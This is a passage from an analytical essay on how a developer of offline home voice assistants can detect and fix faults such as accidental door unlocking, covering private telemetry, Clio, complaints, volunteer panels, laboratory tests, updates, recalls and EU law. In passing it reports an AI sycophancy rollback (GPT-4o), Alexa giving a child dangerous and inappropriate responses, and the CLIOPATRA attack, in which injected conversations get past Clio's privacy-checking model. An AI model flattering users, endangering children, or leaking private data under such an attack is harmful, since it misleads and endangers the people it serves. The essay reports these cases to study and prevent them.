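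Apple uses a different method for longer texts such as emails. It writes synthetic messages, sends numerical representations of them to some devices, and learns which ones most often resemble recent emails on those devices. An assistant's developer could send out a list of invented failures and have each device report which one is closest to something that happened in the home. This would allow looser definitions of failure than a fixed counter does, but the developer would still have to imagine something similar to the real fault.

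In March 2025, Google announced the first use of its attested system, which was to discover new words in its Gboard keyboard (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025, *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*). In October, it extended the system to Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Pixel phones (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*). Inside the protected hardware, the language model Gemma 3 4B sorts transcripts into topics such as reminders or business meetings. Google then receives only noisy totals, with an ε of 1 per user in the published example. According to *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026), the system could process up to about 100,000 inputs in one batch by June 2026, but it still ran only on ordinary processors, which limited the size of the model.

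Recorder is a useful comparison for a voice assistant because its speech recognition runs on the phone. But a transcript can be counted only if the phone sends it out in encrypted form. A household that bought an offline assistant to keep its words in the home might reasonably refuse this, however good the encryption.

Google is using Gascón and Raykova's combined system for a purpose closer to safety monitoring. It is used with SafetyCore, an Android service that supports safety features on the phone, such as protection from unwanted content. Google wants to find out how often the safety classifiers correctly detect a threat, without the content leaving the phone. The announcement gives no value for ε and doesn't explain how a phone would check whether a detection was correct.

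The two-server approach has also been used at large scale. Divvi Up has handled more than 4.5 billion reports in over three years, and as many as 450 million in a single week, according to Jones and Geoghegan. Mozilla uses it to collect measurements from Firefox that might otherwise reveal which websites people visit. Jones and Geoghegan advise newcomers to start with a single counter, such as the number of users who encountered a certain error that day, and the door question can be answered with the same kind of count.

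### Failures that nobody has defined

The device usually can't detect that it has unlocked a door by mistake, although the calculations so far assumed that it can. If it relies on residents to report the mistake, and only a quarter of the affected households notice and respond, the count falls from ten cases to 2.5. No cryptographic method can recover the unreported cases. Faults that nobody anticipated aren't counted, because the device has no counter for them.

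Attested hardware loosens this restriction somewhat. In the Recorder system, analysts can change what they ask the language model, for instance whether the user seems frustrated, and the privacy guarantee still holds. Lagzdin and Ramage also suggest using a model inside the hardware to assess the quality of Recorder's summaries. For the bedtime command, however, a model would need the audio, so households would have to upload their most sensitive data.

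Differential privacy also makes it harder to discover rare categories that nobody listed in advance, because a new label in the results could reveal that somebody's data contained it. A system that finds its own labels therefore has to withhold those with too few cases. Cheu and colleagues support such queries with a second parameter, δ, the small probability with which the ε limit is allowed to fail. With ε = 1, δ = 1 in a million and one label per household, a standard method publishes a label only if its noisy count exceeds about 14. A label for the door fault, with ten cases a month, would appear in only about one month in eight. Pooling three months of data would give 30 cases, which would usually be enough.

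*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool Anthropic built for exploring conversations without a list of expected problems. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The software groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few people or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, and another removes descriptions that contain private information. An analyst can search the remaining descriptions for anything unexpected.

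In a test with 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio reconstructed the known mix of topics with 94% accuracy, and processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules.

Clio is much better than a counter at finding unforeseen problems, but it needs conversation text on a server. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for rare behaviour, however serious. Anthropic found the full privacy protections too restrictive for catching misuse, so when it uses Clio for safety work, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can link the results to accounts.

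Those protections carry no mathematical guarantee either. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed, using a local copy of Clio, that an outsider who could add conversations to the data could extract private information from another person's conversations. In tests with synthetic medical chats, the attack recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The model that checks descriptions for private information missed major leaks.

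Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it. An audit of the data they received found no way to identify users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the auditors did not consider their kind of attack. The attack is not easy, because it requires somebody to insert many conversations and know something about the target, but it is still a good reason to prefer a formal guarantee for data from people's homes. In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) show that such a guarantee is possible for summaries of text too, by applying differential privacy when grouping conversations and picking out keywords.

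All these methods make mistakes in the analysis harder to notice. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The outside researchers practised on a public dataset first, but some questions that worked well there failed on real Claude conversations. The assistant's developer would face the same risk with a counter of quick reversals. If many of them came from children playing with the lock, the developer could not tell from the total alone.

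### Consent and how many homes take part

Even reports with added noise or encryption generally need the household's consent under the ePrivacy rules. Apple's analytics and Google's Recorder system also use data only from people who have opted in.

Participation affects the results far more than the noise does. The published monthly count would reach three in 99% of months if all 100,000 households took part, but in only 47% if a quarter of them did. Without the noise, that 47% would be 46%. Stronger privacy might persuade more households to take part, but neither company reports what share of its users does.

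## Learning from user reports, volunteer households and laboratory tests

Private counting works only if many households agree to send data, and only for faults defined in advance. The developer of the 100,000 assistants can also learn from user complaints, a small group of volunteer households that let it monitor them closely, and its own laboratory tests, none of which require telemetry from ordinary users.

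### From a complaint to a confirmed fault

The developer hears about an unlocked door only if a resident notices it, suspects the assistant rather than the last person who came in, and reports it. The developer's staff then need the software version and a log or recording so they can try to reproduce the fault and look for similar complaints.

Users sometimes do part of this work themselves. In *Very low wake word detection and speech recognition rate on Voice PE*, a thread on Home Assistant's forum, a user switched on the option that saves recordings and listened to them. The spoken command was intelligible, but there was constant background noise that might have interfered with recognition. Listening to the recordings narrowed a general complaint about poor recognition to a suspected microphone problem that an engineer could test.

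Another user, in *Voice Assistant with M5Stack Atom Echo echoes without wake word being used*, reported that a device spoke in the middle of the night when all was quiet. The posted log contained a rambling reply about "human beings and the start of the sun". This looks like the made-up text that Whisper produces from near-silence, although the log line doesn't show which recogniser was running.

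A volunteer's tool, *Voice PE False Positive Detector*, saved a few seconds of audio around each detection of the wake word. If a household never says the wake word on purpose, every saved clip is a false activation, so nobody has to guess the speaker's intent. The project's owner archived it in October 2025.

Open-source projects collect many user reports on public issue trackers. The forms usually ask for the software version and the steps that reproduce the fault, which ordinary complaints tend to leave out, and other users can add their own cases. But the people who fill in these forms are comfortable with log files, and a log posted in public may reveal what somebody said at home. A private report that the device prepares works better for ordinary families.

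### How many affected people report

The best evidence on how many problems voluntary reports miss comes from drug safety. Medicines regulators rely partly on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. Researchers estimate how many go unreported by looking intensively for side effects in a hospital or general practice and checking which ones had reached the reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

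Even serious harms often go unreported. For specific combinations of a drug and a serious reaction, the median under-reporting rate was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, were reported to the national programme. At one Australian centre, by contrast, staff had filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Reporting therefore depends heavily on where the harm is seen and who sees it.

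A family whose assistant mistakenly left the door unlocked may be angrier than a doctor with a sick patient, but it has no professional duty to report the error and may not know that the assistant can make it. The drug figures therefore give only a rough idea of the size of the problem.

Suppose 5% of affected households report. Ten faults a month then produce an average of 0.5 reports, or one every two months. The formula used earlier for partial telemetry gives the chance of at least three in a month:

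1 − e^(−0.5)(1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 1.4%

A developer that waited for three reports in the same month would almost never investigate. If it added reports up over time, the third would arrive after six months on average, by which time the fault would have affected about 60 homes. If it investigated the first report, it would have a 78% chance of starting within three months.

A developer that acts on a single report will often be investigating a mistake. If one household in 1,000 each month wrongly blames the assistant for a door that somebody forgot to lock, and 5% of those households also report it, the developer receives five mistaken complaints a month, or ten for every real one. Checking the device's own record of lock commands would resolve most of them quickly.

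### Harms that nobody reports

Better report forms don't help when the household hasn't noticed a problem. Residents may be asleep the whole time the door is open, and parents may never hear what the assistant told their child. Someone whose accent the recogniser handles badly may stop using the assistant without reporting why.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that harms that build up slowly, such as dependency, rarely produce a single event that someone can report. Every account in the study came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than from the child.

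Even families who notice a problem may give up on the product. According to OECD's *Amazon Alexa Makes Inappropriate Comments to Child, Prompting Parental Outrage* (2026), a mother in Texas removed every Alexa device from her home after one made sexually inappropriate comments to her four-year-old. Her case reached the news, but if she had unplugged an offline assistant without telling anyone, its developer could not have distinguished her from a satisfied customer.

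### Incident databases

The OECD entry belongs to one of two large public collections of AI failures. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 9,218 incidents in the OECD's monitor, which gathers news stories automatically, and 1,460 in the AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions. Just 123 named contributors made 4,932 of that database's 5,866 submissions, and most of these contributors send in articles they happen to read.

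Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. The harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise it as an AI failure, and a record must survive. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. Even if half the cases passed each filter, only 1 in 64 would reach the database, or about two of the 120 door faults in a year. The real number would probably be zero, because newspapers seldom report a door fault when nobody came in through the door.

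*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out that the incidents that are recorded come disproportionately from large companies in English-speaking countries. Which incidents are recorded also depends on the editors' interests. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that a cluster of new entries about Kosovo exists partly because he decided to search the local press. A developer that finds no entries about its assistant therefore learns almost nothing about how safe the assistant is.

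The databases are more useful as a source of ideas for tests. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 361*, an Amazon Echo in 2018 misinterpreted a couple's background conversation as instructions to record a message and send it to one of the husband's employees. The entry contains a single news report, but that is enough to suggest playing hours of conversation to an assistant and checking whether it carries out any commands. Other entries often give little more detail, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that public databases mostly hold high-level information, which helps to identify trends.

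A public complaint can still lead to a quick correction. In 2021, Alexa suggested that a ten-year-old touch a coin to the prongs of a half-inserted plug. Her mother described the incident on Twitter, and Amazon said it fixed the error as soon as it learned of it, according to BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny* (2021).

### Recruiting volunteer households

A panel is a group of households that agree to much closer monitoring than the developer could ask of everyone. Their devices might upload recordings of commands and ask each morning whether the assistant had done anything unexpected. Because the developer knows how many homes are in the panel, it can calculate how often problems occur, which it can't do from complaints alone.

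The developer doesn't know who its users are, but an update could have each device draw a random number that gives it a 5% chance of showing an invitation to volunteer. The developer would hear only from households that accepted. If one in five invited households did, it would have 1,000 volunteer households.

Every adult in a volunteer household should consent separately, because the recordings include everyone in the home. Parents should decide for young children, and a single refusal should exclude the household. Guests need a visible sign and a button that pauses recording. A partner may agree only out of fear, so the developer should also let any member end the recording without giving a reason.

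Payment helps recruit people who have no interest in technology. A flat monthly sum is better than a reward for each fault, which would encourage people to invent faults. The sum should also be modest, because a large one could lead one resident to pressure the others to take part. Paying 1,000 households €10 a month would cost €120,000 a year, before staff and equipment.

Inviting households at random does not remove bias, because four-fifths of those invited declined. Those that accepted may be less worried about privacy, or may speak more carefully because staff may listen. The developer can compare their languages, ages and household sizes with census figures and recruit more households from underrepresented groups, though unmeasured differences will remain.

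Donating speech is much less demanding, because volunteers deliberately record set phrases and nobody listens to their daily lives. Home Assistant's *Help us make voice better in under a minute* (2024) asks them to walk around a room saying "Okay Nabu" into a phone or laptop. One earlier newsletter email had brought in more than 5,800 samples covering 30 languages. In the project's tests, a model trained on these samples missed 5% of genuine wake words, compared with 18% for previous models. The gain in ordinary homes may be smaller if the test samples came from similar volunteers.

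Home Assistant publishes these donated recordings of wake phrases for anyone to use without restriction, so donors who change their minds cannot recall the copies. That may be acceptable for a two-word phrase, but it would be reckless for recordings of family life from a panel of volunteer households. The donated phrases help improve the wake-word detector, but they contain no real failures, so they don't show what happens when a tired resident mumbles a request from the stairs.

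### What a year without failures proves

A panel of 1,000 randomly chosen devices produces 12,000 device-months of data in a year. If a fault occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000 device-months, the panel would produce 1.2 cases a year on average, and the chance of no cases is e^(−1.2), or 30%. After a year without a case, the developer could easily conclude that the fault did not exist.

Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out what such a result can exclude. If a fault affects a share *p* of devices each month, the chance of *n* device-months without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

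(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 12,000 device-months, the limit is 3/12,000, or 1 in 4,000. A year without a failure is therefore compatible with up to 25 affected homes a month among the 100,000, two and a half times the true number. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the developer would need 30,000 device-months without a failure, or 2,500 households for a year.

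The calculation assumes that every device-month is an independent chance for the fault to appear. If the fault occurs only in certain homes, say because of one resident's accent, twelve months in the same home may reveal little more than one month would. In the worst case, the panel provides only 1,000 independent observations, and the limit is 3 in 1,000 homes, or 300 of the 100,000.

Choosing the homes deliberately can help detect a problem. In the earlier example, all ten monthly cases occurred in 20,000 homes where people spoke with a particular accent. A panel of 1,000 of those homes would have six cases a year on average, with a 0.2% chance of having none in a year. But the developer would have to suspect the accent first, and the panel would provide no information about other homes.

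A panel can also help the developer interpret complaint numbers by showing what share of affected homes complain. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared the rate of voluntary reports per dose sold for two eye medicines with the rate in a study that actively looked for side effects. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 panel homes have repeated false activations each month. If 100,000 homes use the assistant, that suggests 2,000 are affected, and if 100 of those complain, 5% of affected homes are reporting the problem.

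If households report 5% of cases, one complaint every two months about an unlocked door implies ten affected homes a month. But people may be more likely to report an unlocked door than a nuisance. In some of the general-practice studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed, 20% of more serious drug reactions were reported, compared with 5% of all reactions. If 20% of affected households reported unlocked doors, the same complaint rate would imply only 2.5 affected homes a month.

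### Replaying speech in the laboratory

Laboratory tests can begin before anyone buys the product. Engineers play recordings to the assistant and compare its response with what the speaker said. A test described in Home Assistant's *Voice Chapter 7* (2024) spreads hundreds of real recordings of the wake word, along with English sentences that don't contain it, over 24 hours of realistic background noise. One run measures both missed wake words and false activations, and engineers can repeat the test at different sensitivity settings.

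The recogniser needs to be tested in a wider range of conditions. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) altered real speech in four languages, one feature at a time. They simulated rooms in which an echo takes 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 seconds to die away, and microphones 4, 8 or 16 metres from the person speaking. They used separate recordings for children, older adults and accented speech. For English sentences read aloud, the average word error rate of seven recognisers rose from 4.1% to 9.5% with echo, and to 15.8% with a distant microphone.

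For one recogniser examined more closely, the worst results deteriorated faster than the average as echo increased. This matters for a voice-controlled lock, because one badly misheard command can open the door even if most transcripts are perfect. *WildSpeech-Bench* (2025) reports that background voices especially harm performance, which is a reason to test with the television on.

The door fault would still be hard to detect in laboratory tests. If each household asks the assistant to lock the door once a day, ten errors in about three million requests is a rate of 1 in 300,000. By the rule of three, the developer would need 900,000 trials without an error to show that the rate was no higher. At five seconds per trial through a loudspeaker, this would take one device 52 days, or ten devices about five days. That is feasible, but playing 500 recordings 1,800 times each would cover less variety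 in voices and rooms than testing with 900,000 different people in different halls.

Speech synthesis can supply more variety cheaply, but much synthetic speech adds little information. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) made synthetic copies of 507 Turkish recordings. They measured the value of each synthetic set by how many randomly chosen real recordings would estimate a recogniser's error rate equally well. A set read by one synthesiser's standard voices was worth about nine recordings. Cloning the original speakers' voices with another synthesiser and adding the sound of their microphones and rooms raised this to between 70 and 122, depending on the recognisers tested.

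Adding room and microphone effects to the synthetic speech improved the estimate only when that speech was easier to recognise than the real speech, and otherwise made it worse. Tuncer and colleagues therefore recommend cloning the speakers of a small real sample and using that sample to choose the settings. Developers need separate permission for cloning, because a resident who sends in a recording of a fault hasn't agreed to let them copy their voice.

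### How well laboratory tests predict real use

Synthetic tests are fairly good at showing which recogniser is better. In *SCENEBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand sounds, models that did well on synthetic audio also tended to do well on a small set of human recordings, although the absolute scores differed. A developer could use such a test to choose between two versions of its software, but not to predict how often the software will open a door by mistake.

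Tuncer and colleagues also conclude that synthetic speech can't locate failures. With one synthesiser's standard voices, 24% of the results were false alarms, in which a recogniser made an error on the synthetic sentence but not on the real one. Tests with synthetic speech can also miss errors that occur with real speech, which is more dangerous. Tay and colleagues found that Whisper Large V3 had an error rate of 3.7% on synthetic English child speech but 21.7% on real child speech. The synthesiser did not reproduce real children's hesitations and unsteady pronunciation.

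They also found error rates of 38.7% to 73.9% for English utterances of fewer than six words, which would include "lock the front door". This category also covers fillers such as "hmm", so the error rates for household commands are probably lower. Still, a developer that tested only long, carefully read sentences would miss a weakness in recognizing short utterances, which its users produce most.

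*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) reports that scores on standard public tests often overstate real ability, and that several models behave in ways specific to a test even when its recordings are artificially altered. Adding noise to a well-known test set may therefore not produce a new test. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports failures with accents, emotion, noise and conversation that established tests of clean speech had not revealed.

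The developer should set aside some private recordings, ideally including real commands from its panel, and never train on them. It can also use them to check its simulations. *Mega-ASR* (2026) repeatedly adjusted its simulated noise, echo and obstruction against real recordings. However, most of this research compares one set of recordings with another rather than with failures in people's homes, so it measures only part of the gap between laboratory and home performance.

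### Retesting the version in people's homes

When a household complains, the laboratory should test the exact software running in that home. This is easier with an offline assistant than with a cloud service, because the model is a fixed file and the developer can keep an identical copy. The developer has to keep the compressed model it shipped, not just the larger one it trained, along with the sensitivity settings and one of each type of microphone.

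If the household supplies a recording, engineers should replay it many times, since a fault may not recur on the first attempt. By the rule of three, if a fault appears in one replay out of 50, about 150 replays give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Engineers can then vary the distance, echo and background noise one at a time to find out what makes the fault more frequent.

Without a recording, engineers can start from the software version and the household's description of the fault, and ask volunteers to speak similar commands. Failing to reproduce the fault doesn't prove the household wrong. If engineers get a recording that triggers the fault and the household lets them keep it, they should test every later version with it.

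### Choosing between the three

The table applies all three methods to the door fault, assuming that 5% of affected households report it and that the panel detects every case.

| | Speed | Cost | Main bias | Unforeseen failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | First report after two months on average | Low: a good form and support staff | People who notice a fault and bother to write | Good, if residents can notice them |
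| Panel of 1,000 homes | First case after ten months on average | €120,000 a year in payments, plus staff | People willing to let others listen | Good for common faults, including some that residents miss |
| Laboratory tests | Days or weeks, even before release | Equipment, recordings and engineers | Conditions that engineers thought of | Poor, except by luck |

Complaints reveal more than their low reporting rate suggests, because they can come from any of the 100,000 homes. At a 5% reporting rate, they reveal as many door faults as a panel of 5,000 households. If a simpler form and a prompt reply raised the rate to 20%, the developer would hear of two cases a month, as many as from a panel of 20,000 homes.

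The developer of the 100,000 assistants should therefore improve its reporting channel before paying for a large panel, and use the laboratory to investigate each credible report. A panel of a few hundred homes is still worth having, because it can reveal common faults that residents overlook and help estimate what share of affected households complain.

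## Correcting faults and limiting harm on devices nobody watches

OpenAI was able to replace its sycophantic version of GPT-4o with the old one in about 24 hours because the model ran on servers it controlled. The developer of the 100,000 assistants can't do this because its faulty recogniser is a file on each device, and each household runs the same risk until it installs a corrected version. Even if the developer knew exactly what caused the fault, the fault would still unlock about ten doors a month.

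### From a confirmed report to a repaired device

Suppose a household sends in a recording and engineers use it to reproduce a fault. Retraining and testing the recogniser could take weeks, so the developer should first release a much smaller change that makes the assistant ask before it unlocks a door.

Before releasing an update, the developer signs it by computing a hash of the file and using a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Every device holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. If someone has altered the file, the check fails and the device keeps its old software. As long as the developer's key stays secret, it doesn't matter whether the file came from the developer's server or a neighbour's USB stick.

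Developers usually try an update on a few devices first. An offline assistant can take part in this trial without identifying itself. Each device draws a random number from 1 to 100, and a note published with the update lists which numbers a device must have drawn to install it that week. If only the number 1 qualifies, about 1,000 out of 100,000 devices install the update.

The developer of a cloud assistant would now watch the error rates, but these 1,000 devices send nothing back, so the trial reveals only obvious faults. If the update stopped 2% of speakers from starting, 20 households would have a speaker that didn't work, and some would complain within days. If it made accidental unlocking ten times as common, there would be one case a month. With 5% of affected households reporting, the developer would wait 20 months on average for a complaint. Volunteer households whose devices do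 send data back should therefore get each update first. Even 1,000 such households can't quickly confirm that an update has fixed the original fault, because they would have had only one case every ten months without the fix.

If the trial goes well, the developer lets more devices install the update. If it goes badly, the devices that installed it have to return to the old version, which engineers call a rollback. Each device keeps a copy of its previous software and restarts with it if the new version crashes or fails a self-test. The developer has to order the rollback for faults that the device can't detect. Devices normally refuse older versions, since an attacker could otherwise reinstall software with a known security hole. The developer therefore gives the old speech recogniser a new version number and signs it again.

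### What an update check reveals

A device that checks for updates reveals its network address, the time of the check and often its software version. The address gives a rough location. If the device checks whenever somebody switches it on, the times also show when the household gets up or comes home.

The developer can avoid most of this. It can publish one small file that lists the latest version of every product, so all devices request the same file and compare versions locally. Each device can check at a random time of day and send no device number. A separate company can relay the encrypted request, so the developer never sees the device's address and the relay cannot read the request.

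These measures limit what the developer knows. If it can't see which version each device runs, it doesn't know how many homes still have the faulty one, though it can make a rough estimate from the number of downloads. If devices have downloaded the fix 80,000 times, at least 20,000 of the 100,000 probably still lack it, and about two doors a month will open by mistake. Updates also use more data, because a device can't download only the changes between versions without revealing which one it has. If the whole file is 500 megabytes, sending it to every home takes 50 terabytes.

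### Recalls for devices that never connect

For a device with no connection, the developer can put the signed file on its website for households to copy to a USB stick, or mail them a stick with the file on it. But households first have to learn of the fault from a public notice or a recall. The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/988*, 2023) defines a recall as any measure aimed at getting a product back from consumers, and requires the company responsible to offer them an "effective, cost-free and timely remedy".

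The European Commission's *Behavioural Study on Strategies to Maximise the Effectiveness of Product Recalls* (2021) found that many recalled products stay in use because people either never hear of the recall or hear of it and do nothing.

Published response rates are hard to compare. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives an overall rate of 65% for 865 recalls overseen by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). That figure includes goods still with manufacturers and shops, which are easy to find. Among consumers the rate is 6%, according to a CPSC figure cited in *Product recall effectiveness and consumers' participation in corrective actions* (Raithel, Hock and Mafael, 2023). Kids In Danger's *Recall Reality* (2024) found an average of 22% for children's products that had already reached consumers. This average covers only 34 of the 96 recalls the organisation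 asked about, and the companies with the largest recalls tended to withhold their data.

| Recalled products | Share corrected | Door faults left per month at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer products, cited by Raithel and colleagues | 6% | 9.4 |
| Children's products in homes, Kids In Danger | 22% | 7.8 |
| Cars in the United States, notes of a CPSC meeting | about 72% | 2.8 |

These rates probably understate how much recalls achieve. *Consumer Product Safety Commission*, a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), notes that people may throw a cheap product away without claiming a refund. CPSC's *Report to Congress Pursuant Section 104(e) Recall Notification Effectiveness* adds that some people keep the product but use it differently. For example, a family that reads about the door fault can remove the assistant's access to the lock and never ask for a repair. The recall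 statistics would count that home as uncorrected, although the fault can no longer open its door.

Car recalls have an advantage because owners are registered. Williams likewise reports that recalls work best when the company contacts buyers directly, and participants in the CPSC's workshop suggested letting people register products through home voice assistants. A later draft request for information, *Draft Federal Register Notice* (Pollitzer and DiMatteo, 2018), asked companies what privacy and other barriers kept them from contacting buyers. An offline developer could invite buyers to leave an email address that it uses only for safety notices, which would identify owners without revealing what they say to the assistant.

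Raithel and colleagues found that recalls were 11.4% more effective on average when the company offered a full remedy, such as a replacement, than when it offered a partial one, such as a do-it-yourself repair kit. A USB stick sent by post is much like a repair kit. If a fault could endanger people, the developer should also offer to replace the speaker.

### Whether the law requires a repair

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which also covers logs and reporting, requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities without delay and supply free security updates. Where automatic updates make sense, they must be on by default, but users must be able to postpone them or switch them off easily.

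These duties last for a support period, which must reflect how long people can be expected to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the expected use is shorter. According to DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission's draft guidance did not treat five years as standard for every product, so an assistant built to last ten years would need longer support. The final guidance, published on 27 July 2026, is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11 2026* (2026) expects authorities to consult it.

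The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to keep each security update available for at least ten years, which helps households that update by USB stick every few years. It also encourages manufacturers to consider releasing the source code when support ends. If a device accepts only software signed by its developer, releasing the code would help only if the developer also let the device accept software signed by someone else.

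The update duties apply from 11 December 2027 and generally not to units sold earlier, so the 100,000 assistants already in homes fall outside them. Even for new units, the duties may not cover the door fault, because a pure recognition error is probably not a vulnerability under the Act. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that "can be exploited by a cyber threat", and "exploited" suggests that somebody takes advantage of the weakness, which a resident who mumbles a command does not do. However, EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include any event that could harm a system's users, and read literally, that might include a misheard word.

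Some fixes would count as security updates. For example, requiring a spoken PIN for unlocking would keep out a stranger shouting commands through the window, and would also prevent most accidental unlocking caused by misheard speech. A retrained recogniser only improves speech recognition, so it might not count as a security update. Because the Act requires security updates to be kept separate from new functions where feasible, a household that installs only security updates might never receive the improved recogniser.

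Product safety law covers some of the remaining risks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) describe the General Product Safety Regulation as a safety net that includes software and low-risk AI products. But the regulation's requirement that manufacturers correct dangerous products doesn't apply to goods with their own EU product rules. The Cyber Resilience Act restores that duty for digital products, except those with specific safety requirements under another EU product law, as Wi-Fi speakers have under the Radio Equipment Directive. That directive has its own duty to correct or recall products, but its safety rules are based largely on those for electrical equipment, and it is uncertain whether a misheard word would breach them.

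Under Directive (EU) 2019/771, which covers consumer sales, the seller must supply the updates that keep a digital product in line with the contract for as long as the buyer can reasonably expect. An assistant that unlocks a door when asked to lock it doesn't meet the contract. But the buyer has to notice the fault before complaining, and the seller is often a shop that can't repair a speech recogniser.

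### Preventing harm that the developer would not see

Because repairs reach homes slowly and the law doesn't clearly require them for a mishearing, the developer should limit in advance the harm a mishearing can cause. The table applies five limits to the door example, using invented but plausible assumptions.

| Limit | Assumption | Door faults left per month | What households lose |
|---|---|---|---|
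| No access to locks by default | One household in five switches it on | 2 | A feature that works out of the box |
| Voice can lock but not unlock | The limit always works | 0 | Opening the door by voice |
| A question before unlocking | One resident in ten says yes without listening | 1 | About 30 questions a month |
| Fixed phrases that sound very different | Confusion falls by nine-tenths | 1 | Natural wording, and easy use by guests |
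| No lock control after three errors in a month | Faults stay independent | About 10 | Lock control in the homes with the most errors |

Letting people lock but not unlock by voice removes this fault completely. Most households would hardly miss voice unlocking, but it matters a great deal to people who can't easily turn a key. The developer can offer it to them as an option, with a confirmation question first. If one household in five chose it, about 0.2 faults a month would remain, or two or three a year.

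Asking the question 30 times a month, at five seconds each, takes only two and a half minutes. The assistant should treat silence as a no, because the resident may already have gone upstairs.

Fixed phrases help only if the developer chooses them well. Speech-to-Phrase restricts people to a list of commands, but "lock the front door" and "unlock the front door" could both be on it. Replacing the first with "good night, house" would make the two much harder to confuse. Fixed phrases also prevent a local LLM from inventing an action, which screening models can't reliably do. The drawback is that people can no longer phrase requests in their own way, so saying "it's dark in the kitchen" won't turn on the light.

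Pausing the feature after repeated errors does almost nothing to limit the door fault, which rarely happens twice in the same home. It would help where a recogniser keeps mishearing one resident's accent, but that resident would also be the first to lose the feature. The key and handle must still work while the assistant is paused, because a door that stays locked can trap people in a fire.

The same defaults suit payments. An assistant that can order goods should have no access to an account until a resident grants it, and should read out the price before paying.

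### Matching what an assistant may do to what its developer can observe

These limits suggest a general rule, that the less a developer can observe, the less its assistant should be allowed to do. Its logic is easiest to see in the harm that a fault causes before it is repaired:

harm before repair ≈ faults per month × months to find and fix the fault × average harm per fault

If one in 50 accidental unlockings leads to a €5,000 break-in, as assumed earlier, the average harm is €100 per unlocking. A developer that saw every case would see the third after nine days. If the repair then took a month, the fault would open 13 doors and cause €1,300 of harm. If the developer instead had to wait six months for a third complaint, the fault would open 70 doors and cause €7,000 of harm. For a song played by mistake, the difference would be trivial. The ability to observe faults therefore matters in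 proportion to the harm they could cause, and a rule that restricted every function of an offline assistant would make no sense.

When faults become rarer, they take longer to find. The developer receives a third complaint only after about 60 faults. If the assistant asked the user a question before unlocking, and this cut faults from ten a month to one, the third complaint would take five years to arrive instead of six months. The question would still spare about 108 homes a year, but the developer of a well-protected assistant should investigate the first complaint instead of waiting for a third.

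One objection is that the rule penalises private products. A cloud assistant that records everyone could open doors on a spoken command, while a private one would have to ask first, so people who wanted convenience would choose the cloud assistant. This is a good argument against using telemetry as the test. A cloud company whose staff review only a small sample of recordings would find far fewer door faults than an offline developer with a good complaints channel. The rule should depend on what a developer can show about the failure in question, whether from private counts, volunteer households or laboratory tests. Even full telemetry reveals a door-lock fault only after it has opened someone's door, so the same limits on door locks should apply to both kinds of assistant.

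Existing law does little to help authorities impose such limits. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, a product is not dangerous merely because a safer one exists. An authority could not ban one-sentence unlocking just because other assistants require confirmation first. It would have to show that the risk was unacceptable, which is hard when nobody has counted the failures.

Users can also switch the limits off. On open-source software they can remove them altogether, and a developer without remote access can't stop them. But the default still protects everyone who leaves it alone, which is probably most people. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly requires automatic security updates but lets users refuse them. To make the choice deliberate, the developer can ask for it separately for each lock, so that a resident who is tired of questions about lamps doesn't also remove the one about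 the front door. This works less well for children, guests and partners, because somebody else chose the risk they live with. The developer could keep a short spoken warning whenever the door unlocks, even when the other limits are off, so that they at least know it is open.
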